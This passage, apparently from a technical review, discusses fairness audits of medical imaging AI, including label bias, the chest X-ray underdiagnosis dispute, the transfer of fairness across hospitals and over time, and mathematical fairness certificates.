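Auditors can partly check the diagnoses by using an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the image. Zhang and colleagues compared their model's probability of "no finding" with whether patients survived their hospital stay and how long they stayed. The model's calibration against the original labels did not differ significantly between groups, but patients whose recorded ethnicity was "Other" died in hospital more often than patients in other ethnic groups with the same score. Their X-rays may have had more undetected disease, but hospital deaths also depend on treatment and on illnesses that a chest X-ray doesn't show.

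### Labels that repeat an old bias

Suppose doctors have correctly diagnosed everyone in group A but have missed 150 of the 500 ill patients in group B, which again has 10,000 patients. One model, trained on diagnoses like these, misses the same 150 patients and catches 280 of the other 350. A fairer model catches 80% of the patients the doctors missed and 80% of those they diagnosed.

| | True sensitivity | True FPR | Measured sensitivity | Measured FPR |
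| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, either model | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Group B, model with the doctors' blind spot | 56% | 10% | 80% | 9.8% |
| Group B, fairer model | 80% | 10% | 80% | 11.1% |

The audit finds almost no gap for the model that misses nearly half the disease cases in group B. The fairer model looks slightly worse because the audit counts 120 of its correct positive diagnoses as false positives.

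In the audit data, the model with the blind spot flagged 280 recorded cases and missed 70. It also flagged 950 patients recorded as healthy and did not flag 8,700 others. The counts would be the same if every diagnosis were correct and sensitivity really were 80%. More data of the same kind would increase all the counts in proportion, so both explanations would still fit. To decide between them, the auditor needs outside knowledge of the label errors, such as the results of an independent test on a random sample of patients recorded as healthy.

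Without that knowledge, an auditor can still work out how much the answer depends on it. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, did this for tools that predict reoffending, where an arrest stands in for a crime and some crimes lead to no arrest. The same reasoning applies to undiagnosed disease. If $R$ patients have a recorded diagnosis, the model catches $C$ of them, and another $U$ patients have unrecorded disease, then

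$$\frac{C}{R+U}\le\text{true sensitivity}\le\frac{C+U}{R+U}.$$

The lower limit applies if the model misses all the unrecorded cases, and the upper limit if it catches them all. In group B, with $C=280$, $R=350$ and $U=150$, true sensitivity could be from 56% to 86%. Fogliato and colleagues consider the extremes unlikely, but the recorded data can't rule them out. They suggest reporting how much label bias would overturn a finding.

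Suppose White defendants in the COMPAS data reoffended as often as Black defendants but escaped arrest more often. Under most assumptions about which White defendants escaped arrest, the racial gaps in error rates would then be larger than ProPublica reported.

Biased labels are also a poor basis for correcting a model. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) randomly reversed different shares of the labels in two groups. If the shares are 40% and 20%, even the best possible model will agree with only 60% of the labels in one group and 80% in the other, so it fails equalised odds on those labels, and forcing it to pass makes it worse. According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), proposed corrections for label bias depend heavily on assumptions about what caused the bias, and nobody can check most of these assumptions against data.

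### The dispute over underdiagnosis

On these grounds, two published critiques challenged the chest X-ray study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, which reported more false "no finding" results in underserved groups. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study's design could not establish whether the models were biased.

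Groups within a dataset can differ in patient characteristics such as age, in how common the disease is, or in how doctors label the same appearance. In the first two cases, an image still means the same thing whoever the patient is, and developers can correct the resulting gaps by resampling or changing thresholds. Systematic mislabelling is harder to correct, and new labels may be the only remedy.

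Disease rates differed by race in CheXpert. Among women over 40, 7% of White patients and 9% of Asian and Black patients had "no finding". Among women under 40, the shares were 15% for White, 14% for Asian and 21% for Black patients. Bernhardt and colleagues would expect a single threshold to produce unequal error rates in such groups, even if all the labels were correct.

Their main objection was that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each dataset at random, so any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels. A model that had learned the doctors' underdiagnosis might then show no gap, and a fair model might show one, as in the example of group B. The gap can be interpreted as underdiagnosis only if the test labels are correct. But then the training labels are correct too, and the model can't have learned to underdiagnose from them.

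This is a strong objection to one explanation of the gap, but a weaker one to the claim that the models performed badly for some groups. That can happen even when every label is correct, for instance if a group is rare in the training data. Bernhardt and colleagues do not suggest that the models were fair.

Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues argued in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022) that researchers must account for confounding factors, which vary between groups and also affect the errors, before attributing a difference to group membership. Age was one such factor in the insurance comparison by Lotfinia and colleagues. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues answered both critiques in one reply in *Nature Medicine* in 2022.

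Some later evidence supports the critics. When Glocker and colleagues matched the racial groups for age and disease rates, most of the "no finding" gap disappeared. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, checked the labels and found no sign that the software's mistakes caused the racial gap. Neither result can show whether the radiologists who wrote the reports missed more disease in some groups than in others.

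### An experiment with deliberately wrong labels

Stanley and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by introducing the label errors themselves. They trained a network to sort about 192,000 mammograms into low and high breast density, and defined groups by machine maker: Hologic (89% of images), GE (8%) and Fujifilm (3%). They then relabelled as low density 30% of one maker's patients in the second-highest of four density categories. They measured all results against the original labels.

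The team set one threshold for all the images, at a false positive rate of 10% on a separate validation set, and tried setting it with correct labels and with biased labels. These are the resulting sensitivities for high density.

| Maker with wrong labels | Labels used to set the threshold | Fujifilm | GE | Hologic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Correct | 92.3% | 91.4% | 91.5% |
| Fujifilm | Correct | 75.0% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
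| Fujifilm | Biased | 72.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Hologic | Correct | 93.8% | 94.3% | 89.8% |
| Hologic | Biased | 84.4% | 82.8% | 51.8% |

When the errors affected the small Fujifilm group, nearly all the harm was in that group. The network could identify the machine's maker perfectly from the image, so it could learn a separate, wrong rule for Fujifilm. When Stanley and colleagues instead put the errors into one of three randomly assigned groups, which the network couldn't tell apart, any loss of sensitivity was about the same in all three.

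The sharp drop in sensitivity for Hologic came mostly from the threshold. When the threshold was set with correct labels, the same network had a sensitivity of 89.8%. With biased labels, its correct calls on mislabelled dense breasts counted as false positives, so keeping the apparent false-positive rate at 10% required a much higher threshold. A hospital that adjusts a good model's threshold using its own flawed records could make the same mistake.

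The experiment assumed that the original density labels were right, and it tested only one amount and direction of error. It grouped images by the machine's manufacturer rather than by type of patient. But networks can also recognise race from chest X-rays, so wrong labels for a small racial group could plausibly cause harm mainly within that group.

### A tool for finding shortcuts in the data

In July 2026, ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* reported that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA had built a tool for finding hidden bias in training data. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) describe the tool, G-AUDIT, in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. G-AUDIT extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for images, to text and tables.

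G-AUDIT looks for shortcuts, which are features that predict the diagnosis in a particular dataset but aren't signs of the disease. ICT Health gives the example of skin photographs from two clinics, one of which sees far more cancer. If the clinics use different cameras, a model could learn to associate one camera with cancer. It could also learn to associate cancer with the rulers that one clinic often places beside a lesion.

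The tool gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility measures how much knowing the attribute $A$ reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis $Y$, using the mutual information

$$MI(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Detectability measures how well a network can work out the attribute from the image. An attribute with high scores on both is a possible shortcut, since it helps predict the diagnosis and a model can find it. When the disease itself affects the image, Drenkow and colleagues train separate networks on benign and malignant cases, so that recognising the disease doesn't help to guess the attribute.

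They applied it to ISIC 2019, a public set of 25,331 skin images.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and image dimensions probably indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. To estimate the possible harm, the team added an artificial mark that was as informative about the diagnosis as these attributes, then reversed the mark's association with the diagnosis in the test images. In this worst case, AUROC fell by about 0.2.

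G-AUDIT is useful before training, but it does not test whether the diagnoses are true. If doctors had missed more cancers in one group, group membership would help to predict the recorded diagnosis, just as it would if that group really had less cancer. Drenkow and colleagues accept that an expert has to judge whether an association is legitimate. The zero for skin colour means only that skin colour gave almost no information about which lesions were labelled malignant, not that a model would work equally well on dark skin. G-AUDIT also depends on what people have recorded, so it could rank the presence of a ruler only if the dataset noted which photographs contained one.

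### Who belongs to which group

Many datasets lack the attributes an auditor needs. Four of the six chest X-ray datasets that Lotfinia and colleagues used record neither race nor insurance. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) compared racial groups in one American mammography dataset but could not in another, which had no data on race.

In MIMIC-CXR, a patient's recorded race may differ between hospital admissions, so Lotfinia and colleagues used the most frequent entry. Their X-ray comparison counts "Hispanic or Latino" as a race alongside White, Black and Asian, but their retinal data record Hispanic ethnicity separately, so a Black Hispanic patient could be in different groups in the two audits. Broad labels such as "Asian" can also group together people whose ancestry, income and disease risks have little in common.

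Recording patients in the wrong group usually makes the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose 20% of the ill patients recorded in group B really belong to group A, and 5% of those recorded in A belong to B. If these recording mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, the measured gap in sensitivity will be 75% of the true one. A 6-point gap would then look like 4.5 points and could pass an audit that allows a gap of up to 5 points.

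Auditors often leave out patients whose race is missing or recorded as "Other", as Lotfinia and colleagues did. That may exclude some of the worst-served patients. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* examined models that identify patients who may need to plan end-of-life care, and one tended to have lower sensitivity for Hispanic men whose recorded race was "Other". Zhang and colleagues also found that patients recorded as "Other" had a higher death rate than others with the same "no finding" score.

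Skin type is often an estimate. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types, based on how easily skin burns and tans in the sun. A photograph doesn't show this, so labellers judge by skin colour, which looks different depending on lighting and camera settings. Merging neighbouring types, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, makes small disagreements matter less but can hide differences within each merged group.

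The law can also limit what an auditor may collect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the use of data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act has a narrow exception for developers of high-risk systems who strictly need such data to detect and correct bias.

Filling in missing group records with race predicted from the X-ray itself could distort an audit, even though Gichoya and colleagues' networks predicted race accurately. A poor image could cause errors in both the race model's and the disease model's output. The errors in the group records would then be related to the errors under audit, and the measured gap between groups could be too large or too small.

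## Does a fairness result carry over to another hospital?

Suppose a chest X-ray model has a sensitivity of 90% on images from fixed scanners and 70% on images from portable ones, which staff wheel to the bedside. These figures are the same for patient groups A and B. At hospital 1, half of the ill patients in each group have a portable X-ray. At hospital 2, the share is 20% in group A and 60% in group B.

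| | Group A: portable share | Group A: sensitivity | Group B: portable share | Group B: sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital 1 | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Hospital 2 | 20% | 86% | 60% | 78% |

An audit at hospital 1 would correctly find no gap between groups A and B. At hospital 2, the same model with the same threshold misses 14% of disease cases in group A and 22% in group B. Testing more patients at hospital 1 would not have revealed this.

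The gap of 8 points is the difference between the groups' portable shares (40 points) multiplied by the difference in sensitivity between the scanners (20 points). The type of X-ray matters more for some products than for others. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial tools, with CT scans as the reference standard. For fluid around the lung, one tool had a sensitivity of 72.3% on standard X-rays and 44.7% on portable ones. The other had 85.6% and 82.6%. With hospital 2's mix of scanners, the gap between groups would be about 11 points for the first tool and 1 point for the second. Patients who need a portable X-ray are usually sicker, so the machine may not fully explain the lower sensitivity, but the gap between groups would arise either way.

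A hospital that knows about such a difference can sometimes correct it without using race or sex. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study by William Lotter in which separate thresholds for different X-ray views reduced a gap in missed disease between racial groups. They also compared racial groups within the same hospital, view and age band. The number of models with a significant gap in false positives fell from 114 to 88 of 117, so view and age probably explain only part of the gap. Some of the fall may also come from having fewer patients in each comparison.

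*Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) suggests making a model fair at every value of a factor such as equipment. According to their proof, fairness then carries over to a site with a different mix of equipment. But their formula for the gap assumes that both groups have the same mix. The model in the example is perfectly fair on each type of scanner and still has a gap at hospital 2, because group B has more portable X-rays there. To avoid that gap, the model would need the same sensitivity on both types of scanner. If hospital 2 uses a scanner that hospital 1 has never had, the audit provides no direct evidence of the model's performance on it.

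### Why a guarantee needs an assumption

An auditor could check every scanner type and still not rule out a large gap in sensitivity between patient groups at another hospital. Any fallible model catches some ill patients and misses others, and the mix can differ between hospitals. Suppose the model catches 800 of 1,000 ill patients in each group during the audit. In group B at another hospital, patients like the 200 it missed might be three times as common relative to patients like those it caught. The model would then catch 800 of every 1,400 ill patients in group B, or 57%, while its sensitivity for group A could stay at 80%. The audit provides no evidence against such a hospital existing, even though every patient there would resemble someone in the audit.

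A guarantee for a new site therefore needs an assumption about how sites differ. It might limit the size of the difference, as some mathematical bounds require, or specify what can and can't change. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) criticises existing work on this problem for covering only particular kinds of shift, requiring knowledge of the new site during training, or assuming that the mix of patient groups stays the same.

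The alternative is to test the model at the new hospital. This replaces the assumption with evidence, but it is a new audit rather than a result carried over from the old one. The earlier example required about 874 ill patients per group, and many hospitals could not find that many locally in a reasonable time.

### What has to stay the same

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) collected conditions under which different measures stay the same at a new site. In the table, $X$ is the image, $Y$ the disease, $A$ the patient's group and $S$ the site. The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the variables after the bar are held fixed.

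| What carries over | What must be the same at both sites | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gap in the share of positive calls | The mix of images within each group | $X \perp S \mid A$ |
| The gaps in sensitivity and FPR | The mix of images among each group's ill patients, and among its healthy patients | $X \perp S \mid Y, A$ |
| The error rate on a given kind of image | The chance that a patient with such an image has the disease | $Y \perp S \mid X$ |

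The scanner example breaks the condition for sensitivity, because ill patients in group B get more portable X-rays at hospital 2. A gap can stay the same by chance even when its condition fails, but nobody can guarantee this.

Sensitivity and FPR can carry over even if the disease becomes more or less common. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that if only the prevalence within each group changes, equalised odds carries over exactly, while some other criteria can drift. Predictive parity can drift because PPV falls when a disease becomes rarer, even if the error rates stay the same.

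This is a reason to prefer equalised odds for a claim that covers several hospitals, but it rests on a strong assumption. At a hospital where a disease is rarer, cases may also be milder and harder to detect, so the images of ill patients would differ too.

Schrouff and colleagues checked whether the conditions held for a model that identifies 26 common skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a US remote dermatology service and tested it on other cases from the same service and on 1,843 from Colombia. They measured how often the model's top three guesses included the correct diagnosis. The largest gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the US data and 12.86 in the Colombian data.

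To find out what had changed, they drew a simple causal diagram in which age and sex affect disease, and all three affect the photograph. They then compared each variable between the two sites, after reweighting the patients so that the variable's causes matched. The mix of women and men was similar, but the patients' ages, their diseases and the photographs had all shifted:

- Patients in Colombia were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40.
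- At the same age and sex, some conditions were more common in one dataset than in the other. Among older women, for instance, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the US data.
- Even for the same condition, age and sex, the photographs differed. Colombian cases of one benign growth in older women had a median of five images, compared with three in the US, though only 18 Colombian cases were available for this comparison.

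None of the three conditions in the table held. This is probably common, because one change in a clinic often affects several variables at once. For example, a new scanner may produce different images and also attract different patients.

Correcting a model at the original site can even make it less fair elsewhere. Schrouff and colleagues trained a second model, on health records rather than images, to predict which patients would spend more than three days in intensive care. They developed it on patients in general intensive care units and tested it in the cardiac units of the same Boston hospital. After they adjusted the predictions for age, the equalised-odds gap almost vanished in the general units but rose from 5 points to 16 in the cardiac units.

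A hospital could run the same tests before adopting a model, but a clean result would not be a guarantee. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the tests' ability to find a shift depends on the number and quality of the samples. The tests also depend on a correct causal diagram and can't detect changes in anything the hospitals don't record.

### Fair in Boston, unfair elsewhere

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, measured how often fairness carries over in practice. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston dataset. Each network was trained to detect one of four labels, which were fluid around the lung, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart and "no finding". The networks covered every combination of these four tasks, four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race), six training methods and 12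 settings, with three repeats of each.

One of the six methods was ordinary training. The others were:

- resampling the training images to balance the groups
- giving more weight to the group with the worst results
- training the network against a second network that tries to identify the patient's group from its internal features (two versions)
- averaging the network's weights over the course of training, a general technique for improving performance on new data.

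Yang and colleagues measured gaps in missed disease, which for "no finding" means gaps in FPR. With ordinary training, the gaps between the youngest and oldest adults were as large as 30 points. For an enlarged heart, the age gap was 20 points, and several correction methods closed it with little loss of AUROC. For "no finding", however, models with smaller error gaps tended to have larger calibration gaps.

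The team then tested the models on data from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston usually had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lung, the age gaps in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For a collapsed lung, the gaps between groups defined by both sex and race had a correlation of −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Across the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation was negative in five and between 0 and 0.5 in three.

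In the other half of the combinations, a smaller gap in Boston was a reasonable sign of a smaller gap elsewhere. But a certifier can't tell from the training site's data alone for which combinations this will hold.

Yang and colleagues also split the gap at a new site into parts:

$$\text{new gap}=\text{old gap}+\text{change for group A}-\text{change for group B}.$$

In the scanner example, sensitivity rises by 6 points in group A and falls by 2 in group B, so the new gap is $0+6-(-2)=8$ points. In a real case, a "no finding" model trained at Stanford had almost the same FPR for women and men there. In Boston, its FPR was about 4 points higher for women and less than 1 point higher for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

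The labels may account for some of these changes. About 40% of the Boston images are labelled "no finding", compared with 10% of the Stanford ones, and a gap that large probably reflects labelling practice as well as the patients. The results for race at new sites come from Stanford alone, because no other external dataset includes race. Yang and colleagues found statistically significant shifts in every distribution they checked, but this is weak evidence of how large the shifts were, since even trivial differences are significant in datasets of this size.

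Even with those reservations, the study is good evidence against relying on a developer's own fairness test. The preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) states that a developer's assurance of fairness "is not a guarantee that this fairness will be maintained in new settings".

Later studies had similar results. Lotfinia and colleagues applied the same models and thresholds at five sites. They found a significant sex gap in false positive rate for 93 of 117 models in Boston, 55 of 117 at Stanford, 46 of 54 in the Spanish data, 36 of 90 in the Vietnamese data and none of 54 in the NIH data. The NIH test set had only 2,797 patients, so low statistical power may partly explain the zero. The models were trained on images from all five sites, so training on several hospitals' data doesn't ensure similar gaps at each.

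Thresholds seem to be a large part of the problem. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), models applied to a new dataset usually kept high sensitivity but produced many more false positives, while AUROC fell much less. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* reports that one commercial product's performance also varied between centres at the manufacturer's fixed threshold.

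### Removing demographic information

Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model that would stay fair at new sites, using only the training site's data. Choosing models whose internal features revealed least about the patient's group led to smaller fairness gaps at new sites, on average, than choosing those with the smallest gap at the training site. Among training methods, one of the two that trained the model against a second network did best.

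*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) argues against removing as much demographic information as possible from a network's features. If the features have the same distribution in men and women, then any score or decision based on them does too. The model then satisfies demographic parity, which is a poor criterion when one sex has more disease. With prevalences of 10% and 5%, for instance, the two groups' overall error rates must add up to at least 5%, however clear the images are.

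A less drastic approach matches the groups' features separately among ill patients and among healthy ones. This produces equalised odds and still lets the model flag more patients in the group with more disease. The match also holds when prevalence changes, for the reason Asiaee and Aryan give, whereas a full match does not.

Parikh and colleagues tested both approaches on Stanford chest X-rays after removing half of the women with the disease to create a difference in prevalence. These are their results for fluid in the lungs.

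| | Ordinary training | Features matched between sexes | Features matched among ill and among healthy patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC for disease | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUROC for predicting sex from the features | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Gap in share of positive calls | 15 points | 1 point | 5 points |
| Equalised-odds gap | 10 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| PPV gap | 8 points | 16 points | 13 points |
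| Calibration gap | 1 point | 10 points | 7 points |

Full matching halved the equalised-odds gap but doubled the PPV gap, and the results for an enlarged heart were similar. A hospital that checked only error rates would have concluded that the model had become fairer, even though the reliability of a positive call now differed more between women and men.

The paper's warning about equalised odds comes from its non-image data. On a Dutch population dataset, full matching increased the equalised-odds gap from 5 points to 31 and cut AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. It also removed more of the group information there, leaving an AUROC of only 0.52 for predicting the group, whereas much of the information about sex remained in the X-rays. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because their methods also left some group information in place.

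Reducing an unnecessarily strong signal about a patient's group may help a model at new sites, but removing it entirely takes away information about disease. This would fit the results of Yang and colleagues. However, Parikh and colleagues did not test their X-ray models at another hospital, so it is unclear how much of the signal it is best to remove.

### Software between the scanner and the model

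Two hospitals can use the same scanner and diagnostic model but different image reconstruction software in between. This software turns noisy data, such as a low-dose X-ray or a fast MRI scan, into a cleaner picture. The FDA has cleared more than 80 devices that use AI for this. Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, tested whether reconstruction affects fairness. They added realistic noise to chest X-rays and brain MRI scans, cleaned the images with three types of reconstruction network, and gave the results to diagnostic models trained on the original images.

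Overall accuracy barely changed. For chest X-rays, the average AUROC varied by only about 1% across noise levels. But across all the experiments, the equalised-odds gap between the sexes grew by a median of 24% of its original size. The original gap averaged only about 5 points, so the increase was small in absolute terms, at roughly 1 point.

For X-rays, the team tested 36 combinations of 12 findings and three reconstruction networks. The sex gap grew significantly in eight combinations and shrank significantly in none. The age gap shrank significantly in eight and grew significantly in four. Some of the changes were around 5 points, enough to use up the whole margin in the earlier examples. In the main analysis, there were no significant changes for race, but the uncertainty was large. The MRI scans showed no significant changes either, but that dataset had only 501 examinations.

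Retraining the reconstruction networks with fairness in mind reduced the median increase in the sex gap to between 8% and 11%. Wohlrapp and colleagues conclude that most of the bias comes from the diagnostic models and that developers should start there. For an auditor, the bigger problem is that the gaps could change while overall accuracy stayed stable. A hospital that replaces its reconstruction software and checks only the AUROC could miss the change.

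### Training on invented patients

Another approach is to prepare the model for patients the training hospital rarely sees. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) adds synthetic images of under-represented groups and conditions to the training data. *CIPHER* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2026) bases a similar method on a causal diagram. It lists four routes by which an attribute such as race or age can affect the images in a dataset, including differences in anatomy, in how a disease looks and in who is included in the data. The software generates X-rays with chosen combinations of disease and attributes, or edits a real X-ray to change either the disease or the attributes while keeping the other the same.

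Researchers trained a diagnostic model on 14,138 real Stanford X-rays plus synthetic ones and tested it on 8,347 X-rays from Boston. The largest AUROC gap between age groups was 0.038 (35.8%) smaller than with a model whose synthetic images varied only the disease, and the largest gap between racial groups was 0.028 (43.7%) smaller. Average AUROC was 0.001 higher.

These reductions are useful and, unlike many fairness results, come from a second hospital. But the percentages imply that gaps of about 0.07 for age and 0.04 for race remained. The study also measured AUROC, so it doesn't show that error rates are more equal at a shared threshold, where Lotfinia and colleagues found most of the differences between races. Jia and colleagues call their framework "a complete theoretical safeguard", which is too strong. The framework can be complete only if the diagram includes every route that matters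 at the next hospital, and one external dataset can't establish that.

### The same hospital, later

A fairness result can also stop holding at the hospital where it was measured, because conditions there change. *A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* lists scanner software, imaging protocols, clinical workflows and patient demographics among the things that change over time. Suppose hospital 1 opens an emergency ward that mostly serves group B, and the portable share among that group's ill patients rises from 50% to 80%. Sensitivity in group B drops to 74%, while group A stays at 80%. The original audit was accurate when it was done, but it no longer describes how the model performs at hospital 1.

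Some changes affect only one group. Parikh and colleagues give the examples of new diagnostic criteria that fit one group better and a new contraceptive that changes women's risk of a disease. If such a change alters only prevalence, equalised odds still holds but predictive parity can fail. New diagnostic criteria may also change which patients count as ill, and then the measured error rates can change too.

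The best long-term evidence comes from surgery rather than imaging. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed models that predict readmission, death and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation, using 1,739,666 cases from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained the models on 2013 data and measured the gaps by race and sex every quarter until 2023. The gaps changed over time, both in the original models and in versions the researchers kept updating.

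Updating a model affected its overall performance more than the gaps between groups. When the gaps had started to drift, an update sometimes restored fairness and sometimes widened them. An update could also widen gaps that had been stable. A hospital that updates a model to keep it accurate therefore has to measure its performance for each group after every update and monitor it between updates.

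## What can mathematical fairness certificates prove?

An audit's results can change with the hospital and the year, so researchers have looked for mathematical proofs that cover more than the patients in one test. Most of these proofs are sound, but their usefulness to a hospital depends on whether anyone can check their assumptions and whether patients would care about the fairness condition being proved.

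### Worst cases under a limited shift

*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Weber and colleagues, 2022) defines a certificate as an upper limit on the model's average error (or another measure of loss) in any population that meets two conditions. The disease must be equally common in every patient group, and the population must lie within a chosen distance of the training data.

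They use the Hellinger distance. If each kind of patient $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of one population and $q_i$ of another, the distance $H$ is given by

$$H^2=1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}.$$

It is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations that share no kind of patient. Suppose a model has these error rates on its training population.

| Patients | Share of population | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
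| Group A, ill | 5% | 20% |
| Group A, healthy | 45% | 10% |
| Group B, ill | 2.5% | 40% |
| Group B, healthy | 47.5% | 10% |

The average error is 11.25%. In the simpler version of the certificate, the error rate in each row stays fixed and only the shares change. If $p_{s,y}$ is the share of patients in group $s$ with disease status $y$, and $E_{s,y}$ is their error rate, the certificate is the largest possible value of

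$$\sum_{s,y}k_s r_y E_{s,y}\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{s,y}\sqrt{p_{s,y}\,k_s r_y}\ge 1-\rho^2.$$

Here $k_s$ is the new share of patients in group $s$, $r_y$ is the new share with disease status $y$, and $\rho$ is the largest distance allowed. Every group has the same $r_y$, so prevalence is equal across groups. With $\rho=0.1$, the worst population has a prevalence of about 15% in both groups, and the average error is 13.2%.

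This model misses 20% of ill patients in group A and 40% in group B. The limit is still only 13.2% because most patients are healthy, so missed disease has little effect on the average. Kang and colleagues also prove that if the error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ for both ill and healthy patients in every group, then sensitivity and FPR each differ between groups by at most $\varepsilon$. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 40%. To certify a gap of at most 5 points this way, a model would need a sensitivity of at least 95% and an FPR of at most 5% in every group.

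Another problem is that the certificate covers only populations with equal prevalence, which excludes a real hospital where 10% of group A and 5% of group B have the disease. Kang and colleagues chose this condition because the fairness criteria can all hold together when prevalence is equal. In the example, no population with equal prevalence lies within a distance of 0.034, so a $\rho$ below that would give no certificate. Kang and colleagues also warn that users could misread the certificate, which does not imply a fair prediction for every individual and may not imply fairness by other criteria.

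A more general version also lets the patients within each row change, up to a limit. The team tested both versions on six datasets covering topics such as income, reoffending, credit and health, using networks with two layers of 20 units. They generated 30,000 random populations for each comparison. The simpler certificate was usually close to the worst error they found, while the general one was looser. None of the datasets contained images, but the calculation needs only summary statistics about a model's errors, so it could be applied to an imaging model.

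Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, limit the growth of the fairness gap itself. If only prevalence changes, the equalised-odds gap does not grow at all, as Asiaee and Aryan also proved. The demographic parity gap can grow, but for two groups the increase is at most

$$B_A\,|\text{sensitivity}_A-\text{FPR}_A|+B_B\,|\text{sensitivity}_B-\text{FPR}_B|,$$

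where $B_A$ and $B_B$ are the largest changes in prevalence allowed. With a sensitivity of 80%, an FPR of 10% and changes of up to 3 percentage points in each group, the gap can grow by at most 4.2 points.

The bound is looser when the mix of images changes but the chance of disease for a given image does not. Each group then adds up to $\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)V}$ to the demographic parity gap. $\beta$ is the fraction of the group that the model flags, and $V$ is the variance of how common each kind of image is at the new hospital divided by how common it was at the old one. If the model flags 13.5% of group B and portable X-rays rise from 50% to 60% of the group's images, the ratio is 1.2 for portable images and 0.8 for the others. $V$ is then 0.04, which adds 6.8 percentage points to the bound.

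Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on about 1.6 million US Census records, using models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For models moved from 2014 data to 2018 data, the bounds overestimated the change in the gap between women and men but had the right order of magnitude. For models moved between states, the demographic parity bound was useful only at some thresholds. The bounds do not cover a shift in which prevalence and the images of ill patients both change, the kind Schrouff and colleagues found between the US and Colombian skin clinics.

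### Can a hospital measure its distance?

These bounds help a hospital only if it can show that its patients fall within the assumed distance. Suppose a model catches 80% of ill patients in one group. At a new hospital where that group's ill patients are at a Hellinger distance of 0.1 from the original ones, the model could catch as few as 68%. The distance would have to be at most 0.042 to rule out a drop of more than 5 percentage points.

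Even modest changes exceed that. In the previous section's scanner example, group B's portable share was 50% at one hospital and 60% at the other. That difference alone is a distance of 0.071, although sensitivity fell by only 2 points.

The certificate needs a maximum for the distance. A hospital can calculate the distance for anything it records, such as age or scanner type, but this gives only a minimum because the images may also differ in ways nobody recorded. Comparing the images directly doesn't give a useful maximum either, because two hospitals will have almost no identical images. That is consistent with any distance up to 1 unless someone adds assumptions about which images count as alike.

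The hospital could test the model on its own patients, but then it would no longer need the bound. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) notes that such a test requires large, matched and labelled groups of patients for the specific task and shift. The paper proposes testing on artificially altered images instead, so the results depend on how realistic the alterations are. Shift bounds seem more useful for finding how small a change could break a fairness claim than for certifying that a model is safe at a particular hospital.

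### Proving that similar patients get similar results

A verifier can prove individual fairness without assuming anything about the mix of patients. The methods come from research on whether tiny changes to an image can change a network's output (adversarial robustness). The verifier defines a set of similar inputs and calculates the range of scores the network can give them.

For example, suppose a model gives an image the score $2x_1-x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the brightnesses of two pixels, and calls it positive if the score is above 0.5. An image with brightnesses of 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.6. If an image counts as similar when neither pixel differs from this one by more than 0.01, all similar images score between 0.57 and 0.63. We can therefore be certain that the model calls all of them positive, even though there are infinitely many.

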